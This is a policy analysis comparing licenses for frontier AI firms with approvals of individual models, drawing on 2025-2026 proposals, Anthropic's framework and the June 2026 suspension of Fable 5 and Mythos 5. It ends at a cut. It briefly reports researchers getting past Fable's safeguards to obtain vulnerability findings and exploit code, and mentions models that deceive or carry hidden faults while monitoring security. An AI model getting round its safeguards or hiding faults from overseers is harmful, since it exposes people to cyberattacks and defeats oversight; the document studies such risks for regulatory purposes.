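# Licensing frontier AI firms or approving frontier AI models: what each design covers and misses

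## What a firm license and a model approval each regulate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Few companies train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten companies do so in the United States and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Many legislators and researchers fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. One response is to require government permission for work on frontier models, as governments already do for banks, medicines and nuclear plants.

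A firm license permits a company to develop frontier AI as long as it keeps meeting conditions on how it operates as a whole. A model approval permits a company to train, release or keep in service one named model, and a regulator grants it after reviewing evidence about that model. A government could adopt either or both.

"Frontier" can mean models at the current cutting edge or models above a fixed level of risk, a distinction Toner and Fist drew when reporting on workshops they helped run in 2023. The first group changes as the field advances, while the second keeps growing because a model that was dangerous when new stays in it after better ones overtake it. Statutes mostly avoid choosing between these meanings by measuring the amount of computation used in training.

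### From training run to product

A developer first builds or rents a cluster of thousands of specialized chips, then trains the model on it, as the RAND analyst Gregory Smith (2024) described in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever holds a copy can run the model and change it. The weights begin as random values. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a collection drawn from much of the internet, and the training software adjusts the weights after each error.

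Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is a count, not a speed, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) uses the same amount of compute however long it takes.

Training runs often fail partway, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and restart from an earlier one. Each checkpoint is itself a model that someone could run, test or steal well before training ends. A regulator who approves a model therefore has to specify which checkpoint the approval covers.

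Post-training then turns a text predictor into something people can use. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. The standard view used to be that pretraining took about 99 percent of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total, and that many expected the share to rise. A system's abilities also depend on more than the model's weights. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more computing time per question, and the software around it can add abilities.

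AI companies often deploy a new model internally first, and staff may use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Some models never go beyond internal deployment, but they can still cause harm outside the company. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

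A developer can release a model in two ways. It can offer the model through an interface (a website, an app, or a connection for other companies' software) while keeping the weights on computers it controls, which lets it watch for misuse and switch the model off. Or it can publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can then download and alter them, and the developer cannot get them back.

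The model keeps changing after release. Its developer adds post-training, safeguards and tools, often without changing the name. Other people make derivatives of it, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data) or by distilling it (training a second, usually smaller model on its outputs). Many businesses, called downstream deployers, do neither and build a product on a model that another company developed.

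### Two kinds of permission

Any licensing or approval scheme has to specify who needs permission, for which acts, when a regulator checks, and what the regulator can take away.

The clearest current example of a firm license is the National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released on October 1, 2026. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Companies would have to meet the charter's terms both to enter the AI industry and to stay in it, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), a release from Jayapal's office. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches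 Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each charter would need reapproval every ten years. The worst offenders could lose their charters, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likened to a corporate death penalty.

A firm license is held by a company and permits it to be in the AI business. Checks begin when the company enters the business and continue for as long as it operates. The government can withdraw permission for the company's whole AI operation, including models that nobody has complained about. Jayapal's version is very broad, with union seats on boards and a ban on owning search engines. A narrower license could apply only to the few companies that train frontier models and set conditions on security and testing alone. Any firm license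 must define the firms it covers, and Jayapal's framework does not yet define "AI company."

A model approval is held by whoever wants to train or release a particular model. The regulator reviews evidence about that model at a set stage, and withdrawing the approval stops that model but not the company's other models or research. The United States regulates medicines roughly this way, with rules that apply primarily to each drug rather than to its maker.

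What a model approval covers depends on whether it is required for training, release or continued service. Smith imagined a chain of permissions in which Microsoft would need one for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) likewise lists "pre-approvals" and "release gate regulation" as separate tools. Before training, a regulator has no model to test and must judge a plan, including the intended compute, the security of the site and the record of earlier models. The regulator can test the finished model before release, but by then the company may have been using it internally for months. As a partial remedy, Smith suggested granting a deployment license only if the developer had also trained the model safely. If a model also needs approval to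 stay in service, somebody has to decide how much an update may change it before the old approval lapses.

Approval is stricter than registration. Toner and Fist described a registry that would have to list a model before anyone could legally use, sell or buy it. The developer would report its compute, training data, test results and safety practices without having to wait for approval. They thought a registry was feasible in 2023 but licenses to train were premature, because neither mature safety practices nor a competent agency existed.

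Several of this year's proposals would instead give the government a power to block models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft under which the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a blocking power, along with a duty of care on AI companies. Under either proposal, the developer may go ahead until the government acts, whereas an approval scheme makes the developer wait for the government to agree. If the agency is short of staff or evidence, the model is therefore released under a blocking power but held back under an approval scheme.

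### Trigger and substance

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings someone under it, and its substance is what it then requires. People debating "model-based" and "entity-based" regulation often conflate the two, although a legislator can choose them separately.

Ball and Ramakrishnan separated a law's trigger, which determines whom it covers, from its requirements. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They left the requirements open and said they could range from mild to strict, so a law with this trigger might require a license or only a published document.

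Conversely, a fact about a model can trigger duties for the whole company, as it would have under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with European rules by the think tank CSIS, gives the bill's main threshold as a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train. Among other duties, the developer of such a model would have had to inform employees of their whistleblower protections, which concern how a company treats its staff rather than the properties of a model.

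| | Duty concerning one model | Duty concerning the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: a fact about a model** | EU AI Act: a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must evaluate it | SB 1047: a model passes 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, and its developer must inform staff of whistleblower protections |
| **Trigger: a fact about a company** | Jayapal's charter: a company is an AI company, and each high-risk system it makes needs federal approval before release | Ball and Ramakrishnan: a company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, and rules on guarding research secrets could follow |

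The lower left cell also shows that Jayapal's framework is not a pure firm license, since it contains a model approval for high-risk systems.

Most recent proposals set conditions on both the model and the company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a developer that has begun training a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Federal examiners would continuously inspect the developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and "deployment" would include use inside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover a system that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned the company at least $500 million in the prior year, but only if the company offers the system to others.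 Although the two proposals have fairly similar thresholds, an unreleased model could count only under the first.

### Duties without permission

No frontier AI statute in the United States or the European Union requires a firm license or a model approval. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing severe risks and choosing safeguards. The EU AI Act also requires developers to evaluate the largest models, reduce their risks and secure them. A developer that meets these requirements may train and release models without government approval.

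ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claimed that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair criticism of the state laws, which leave developers to write their own frameworks, but it is harder to reconcile with the European act, which requires developers to reduce the risks.

The U.S. government has still acted against individual models. An executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary testing before release, but that month the government used export controls to bar non-U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. By August ARI was complaining that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." ARI is campaigning for a statute and gives no count, so "regularly" may overstate the frequency. But if the complaint is right, American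 developers already face something like model approval, without published criteria.

Congress has since produced many proposals but no law. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 would have independent auditors verify a developer's safeguards before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions no license. Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, another House bill on developer oversight, at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won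 both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Any comparison of the two designs therefore has to rely on proposals and on statutes that impose duties without requiring a license or model approval.

### The case of developer A

An invented company helps to keep the comparison concrete. Developer A makes a frontier model, M, and over one year the following happens.

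| Month | Event | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| January | A trains M | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| March | A begins to use M internally | |
| June | A releases M | |
| August | A updates M | |
| October | A publishes the weights of a small model distilled from M | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| November | A customer fine-tunes M | 10^23 FLOP |
| December | A foreign laboratory offers a rival to M | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |

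The distilled model took one seventy-fifth of M's compute, the customer's fine-tuning one three-thousandth, and the foreign rival a little over a quarter. These fractions are a poor guide to what each system can do, because the customer starts from everything M has already learned and the distilled model learns from M's outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, could outperform many much larger frontier models of its day in mathematics and coding. A also does not initiate every event in the table. The customer acts in November for its own reasons, and the foreign laboratory may have no dealings with A.

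## The case for licensing the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan's July 2025 Carnegie paper makes the fullest argument for regulating the company. Their proposal, entity-based regulation, is broader than licensing. It would apply to companies whose spending passes a threshold, and it leaves open what those companies would have to do. The mildest version would only require a company to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter one might require it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in independent auditors before its most dangerous decisions. Their example of the strictest kind is US regulation of nuclear power plants, which involves an operating license for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

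They decline to say where on this range a law should fall, partly because the two of them may disagree. So their reasons may show that the company is the right thing to regulate, but anyone who wants a license still has to explain why the company should need permission.

### Training compute as a proxy for danger

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why training compute attracted legislators. As long as developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, every advance needed scarce chips and energy, which a regulator could track. A regulator could also use scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, to roughly predict what a training run would produce.

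Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators often rely on proxies, but they argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1, released in September 2024, reason before answering, instead of building the much larger model many people had expected. Its results improved with inference compute (the computing done on each question), which a training-compute threshold does not count. The small o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold, and a few months later o3-mini, also small, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. A developer can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and there is no good reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model just because each member took less compute to train.

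Even the count of training compute is open to dispute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes compute used to generate artificial training data, compute lost when a run failed and restarted from a checkpoint, and the everyday running of a model that goes on learning after release. In the hardest of Ball and Ramakrishnan's cases, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a successor that stays below it. They accept that lawmakers could settle all of these questions. But different states may settle them differently, and a developer has a reason to prefer whichever count keeps its model just under the threshold. Regulators have had little to check the count against. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order (since rescinded) and Britain's voluntary arrangements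 all relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators could instead use a threshold that moves, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, suggests covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. Alternatively, Congress could set a basic definition and let an agency update the details, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes.

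A moving compute threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it also exempts models that are as dangerous as before. Developer A's model M took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Once another company trains a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and the law no longer covers M. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a more basic objection, that updating the threshold doesn't help if compute stops tracking capability.

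### What the evidence since 2025 shows

The most careful test comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of model ability, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted an equation of this form, where y is the score as a fraction and c is training compute:

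ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(c) + release-period effect + developer effect + remainder

The coefficient means that ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The remainder is due to whatever made a model better or worse than expected from its compute, date and maker.

At the top of the field, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model of 2025 in the data had taken about 5,000 times as much compute as the best of 2023, and that growth outweighed other factors. Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. The compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

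So compute was still a good guide to which companies led, but not to what a smaller model could do. A large limitation of the study is that Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on inference compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on those models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. They also had to use outside estimates of compute for the big proprietary models, but leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern.

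*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines how well the best models built on a given amount of compute perform after post-training. This upper limit on performance rose consistently with compute, even though larger base models (those with only pretraining) sometimes scored below smaller ones. This suggests that compute is more useful for roughly estimating the limit than for predicting how a particular model will perform. The limit for a given amount of compute also rises over time because techniques improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in about two years.

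*Beyond Training* (September 2026) cites four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model that stays under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding a model, and spending heavily on inference. It concludes that thresholds remain useful for screening models during training but do not govern what happens afterwards. That seems right, and it supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of compute as a sole test. Their stronger claim, that inference would contribute about as much as training compute to what frontier models can do, has not yet been measured well.

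### Dangerous capabilities as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that applying the law directly to any model that shows a dangerous ability, rather than relying on a proxy, would give companies a reason not to look for dangers, because finding one would bring them under the law. For now, the public depends on developers to look. Researchers also disagree about how to measure some of the relevant properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and these may first appear during training, when they are hardest to detect.

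In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are more sympathetic to testing models for dangerous capabilities. They want a threshold to match the purpose of the law, and such a test suits a safety law better than a count of training operations does. But they point out that a developer can test the model only after building it, which is too late for any duty about how to train it, and they doubt that evaluations are trustworthy enough yet.

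Outside testers would weaken the developer's incentive not to test its model, since the developer would no longer decide whether testing happened. But the law would still have to require the developer to let them in, and a requirement triggered by a fact about the company can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out a capability trigger for clear and extreme cases, though they would write it cautiously.

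### Risks that belong to no single model

The argument so far concerns only the trigger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law with a compute threshold and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. Their case for regulating the whole company rests on harms that have little to do with any model's properties, and that a regulator examining only models would have no reason to notice. A developer may guard a powerful algorithm badly, so that a foreign government steals it and trains its own models. An unvetted employee may sabotage safety systems. A company may quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things.

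Other risks arise from how a developer uses its models together. Its most capable model might be able to act on its own for long periods but lack certain non-public data about biological threats, while a much weaker model in the same company has the data. A reviewer who tests each model separately might pass both and miss the danger of connecting them. Similarly, if a developer uses a model with hidden faults to build its successor and monitor the company's security, the faults could spread to systems that looked sound when last examined.

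An approval scheme could deal with part of this by testing whole systems instead of bare models, but it would have more trouble with combinations that exist only inside the company and change from week to week. A license for developer A would cover M from January, including A's internal use from March, as well as the small distilled model of October, which a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses. The regulator would not have to decide whether the August update had made M a new model. The customer who fine-tunes M in November would not need a license unless it were itself a large developer.

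### Banks and drugs

American law regulates banks largely as institutions and medicines largely as products. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this to a difference in risk. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. What a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug riskier. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, whereas AI development changes quickly. They conclude that AI companies resemble banks, especially because hundreds of millions of people may depend on one system that its developer keeps changing and attackers keep probing.

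The comparison works best for models that a developer runs on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, its later conduct has little effect on that model, and the drug looks like the closer match. Even then the match is imperfect, because outsiders can modify the weights in a way they can't modify a pill.

Aircraft regulation suggests that governments may not have to choose between overseeing the firm and reviewing the product. American regulators approve new aircraft designs, but they gradually delegated much of the work to manufacturers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys about the employees who were meant to represent the regulator, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two crashes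 killed 346 people. Pressure inside the company helped to weaken the product approval, which is a good reason to add oversight of the company, rather than to substitute it for product review.

### Spending and revenue as triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger, which counts past and planned research spending, is only an illustration. A legislature could change the figure, count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures. Targeting firms is attractive because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, so lawmakers without technical training can keep up with it. A high threshold would also spare startups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few firms.

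Bommasani and colleagues' warning against generic developer thresholds does not apply to a threshold based on spending on AI research. Three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, they called generic thresholds "generally undesirable", but they were objecting to customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works. Such measures can miss a small company that builds an influential and possibly risky model, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did. Even OpenAI and Anthropic are small by some ordinary business measures, such as head count. A threshold based on overall size could also cover a very large company from another industry that is only trying AI out.

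They also judge any threshold by how early a company can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A company can know early whether a spending threshold applies, because it sets its budget before it trains anything. Spending is harder to measure. A company like Google would have to decide which salaries and chips belong to frontier research, so some of the accounting disputes that arise over compute would also arise over spending. Financial auditors can check last year's spending, but they would largely have to take the company's word for this year's plans. That matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, an earlier New York AI law let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many concluded that they had nothing to do.

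Legislators have preferred a revenue test. According to Maldonado, the laws in California, New York and Illinois and the draft Great American AI Act in the House combine a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one of $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but a well-funded laboratory could spend billions on a model, use it only internally and sell nothing, staying below the revenue threshold while far exceeding Ball and Ramakrishnan's. Requiring both compute and revenue also narrows the law, since a developer below either threshold avoids the heavier duties.

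### Evasion, smaller firms and careful firms

A company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that there are already legal ways to deal with this kind of evasion. Courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators ask who controls an affiliate. They add that evasion would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. This is convincing for companies under one owner, but less so for partnerships in which one company pays for the computing and another, separately owned, does the research. A statute would have to specify which company that spending is attributed to.

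Dangerous models from firms below the threshold are a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. For the remaining risk, they write, "we do not have any very good answer." They mention separate rules for smaller developers, if there were few enough of them, and restrictions on possessing or using powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty. They most readily endorse making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

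Falling compute costs make this concession larger than it looks. Ball's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that capabilities which take enormous compute today, including those of Anthropic's Mythos, will take much less within 18 months. He meant this as an argument against model-based thresholds, but a capability that needs less compute also costs less money, so a company could eventually reproduce it for far less than $1 billion. The 8,000-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found is for a modest test score, so it doesn't show how quickly dangerous capabilities get cheaper. A spending threshold can identify the companies advancing the frontier, but over time it will miss more of those who have a model at a given level of danger.

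A remaining objection is that a well-run company may still release a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not address this objection directly, but their paper contains a reply, which is that rules for a company can include duties about its models. A developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous capability it has found, and to disclose any major decision likely to add a serious risk, whether or not the result would count as a new model. They also think safety usually depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model alone.

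This answer works well when the company's procedures would catch the problem. But suppose Developer A follows every procedure in its license, and its tests still fail to show that its model M can help someone design a pathogen. A government laboratory then discovers that it can. A has not broken any condition of its license, so if the regulator can only withdraw the license, it must either close the whole company or leave M in service.

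Ball's 2026 essay partly fills in what the Carnegie paper left open. He proposes private auditors licensed by the government, often called independent verification organizations, and says the government could require the largest developers to hold a certificate from them to take part in the field. This would effectively be a firm license. He also argues that it has a commercial advantage over approving models one by one. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so every week of waiting is expensive, while auditors inside the company can work without holding up each release. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit from avoiding those delays, but this doesn't affect whether the economic argument is sound.

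He admits that auditors would at first mostly check whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, because nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard. This is a persuasive reason to start auditing now but a weak basis for granting or refusing permission, since a company could keep its license by faithfully following a poor plan. To stop M, the regulator would need a standard that A did not write and the power to act on one model without closing the company.

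## The case for approving each model

Model approval would let a regulator hold a model to a standard set outside the firm and block that model without blocking the developer's others. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The paper's main example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States.

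In such a system, the tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can also insist on how the company tests it. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would need themselves. Drugmakers earn most from their newest products, so they have good reason to behave well toward the agency that will review the next one. The same should be true of AI developers, which recover much of a model's cost within a few months of release.

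The basic argument for approving each AI model is that the public is exposed to the model itself, however well its developer is run, and that testing the model is the most direct way to learn what it can do.

### From an "FDA for AI" to Anthropic's framework

The comparison with medicines entered the American debate in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that he wanted an FDA-like regime for AI deployed on a large scale. The same year, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that developers assess a frontier model's risks before release and let outsiders examine it. The paper also discussed licensing as a way to enforce such standards. Other proposals would have required licenses to train models or run large data centers. Libertarian groups quickly opposed the idea, as Carpenter and Ezell recount.

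In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why the company at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law requiring more could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the real danger. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort.

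He now thinks the risks have arrived, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed the danger of AI-assisted hacking. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fails a high safety standard.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a more detailed plan that accompanied the essay, would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, provided that the developer also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or puts over $1 billion into AI research and development each year. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The spending test covers laboratories that a revenue test alone would miss. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later, in case dangerous models become cheaper to train.

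Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to start engaging at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in them within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models, then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of each risk. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to prevent developers from picking the most lenient.

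Anthropic is less definite about who could stop a model, and offers options instead of a single recommendation. In the main one, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports or outside evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

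The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in service. One suggested safeguard would require the agency to go to court first, as in the Anthropic draft bill that Baker Botts summarized.

This is not strictly approval, because the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The outside evaluator would not have to finish before release either. It would mainly review a risk report that the developer must publish at least every six months, so M could be in public use for months before the evaluator published an opinion on it. Another suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a government laboratory found a danger in M that A's tests and the outside evaluation had both missed, the agency would have no violation to act on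 unless the laboratory counted as an evaluator. Anthropic hopes a government body can eventually fill that role.

Much of the framework concerns the company. A developer would have to name an officer accountable for its safety framework, certify its compliance every year, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would need a security program covering weights, training systems and internal development, as well as anonymous channels for staff to raise concerns. Its risk reports would have to consider internal deployment. Even the ban on deploying further models partly penalizes the whole company, since the violation may concern only one model.

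Anthropic has an interest in these rules. It would have to follow them, but so would its largest competitors, and fixed grounds for intervention would protect it from the kind of order it received that same month.

### What approval could do about M

Under a full approval scheme, A would submit M to the regulator before the June release. Evaluators would first test M with its safeguards off, to measure its most dangerous capabilities and how far they exceed those of models already available. They would then switch the safeguards on and try to get around them. An inspector reviewing A's procedures could confirm that A had run such tests, but would need to repeat them to know whether A's results were correct.

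The regulator could use the results to attach conditions to M's approval. Anthropic's releases of June 2026 show how specific these could be. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public got Fable, which comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. Anthropic chose this arrangement itself, but a regulator could write a similar one into M's approval, allowing anyone to use M with the classifiers on but only vetted organizations to use it with them off.

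If M later proved more dangerous than the tests suggested, the regulator could withdraw M's approval without closing A. Closing a company that millions of people rely on would be so disruptive that a regulator might never do it, so the threat to withdraw approval is more credible. Withdrawal works only while A keeps M on computers it controls, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Voluntary review and forced withdrawal in 2026

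In June 2026, the United States tried two very different ways of controlling individual models. On June 2, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Their developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, whom the government would help select.

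The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI." Mondaq reports that the 30-day window replaced a proposed 90-day review.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in that they cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but useful for making biological weapons could fall outside them.

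On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed a compulsory restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. An export control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

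The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

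On June 26 the government let some American users have access to Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to show that the alarm was exaggerated. But if its comparison is right, the government forced a product off the market over something that rival products could also do.

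On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer." OpenAI said the model had not reached the critical level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had found the beginnings of an exploit in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one.

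The administration had lifted these limits by July 8, but a White House official denied having given OpenAI any approval, saying the company didn't need one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two products overnight and would have found the request hard to refuse. Mondaq expects companies to feel similar pressure to join the voluntary review, because those that stay out may attract national security scrutiny and damage their reputations.

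These episodes show that the government can already stop a model quickly, and why that power needs a statute. An export control was a poor tool because the worry was that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards, which has little to do with the user's nationality. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the administration. Bove recounts that the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no proof that this influenced the June directive, but a government acting on unpublished criteria can't easily dispel the suspicion that it did.

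Anthropic responded by repeating that the government should have the power to block models, under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. In its framework, Anthropic suggests holding equally capable models to the same standard and letting developers appeal quickly to the courts. The blocking power that Senate negotiators want could provide a legal basis for such a process, but Congress has not enacted it.

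### Defining the product

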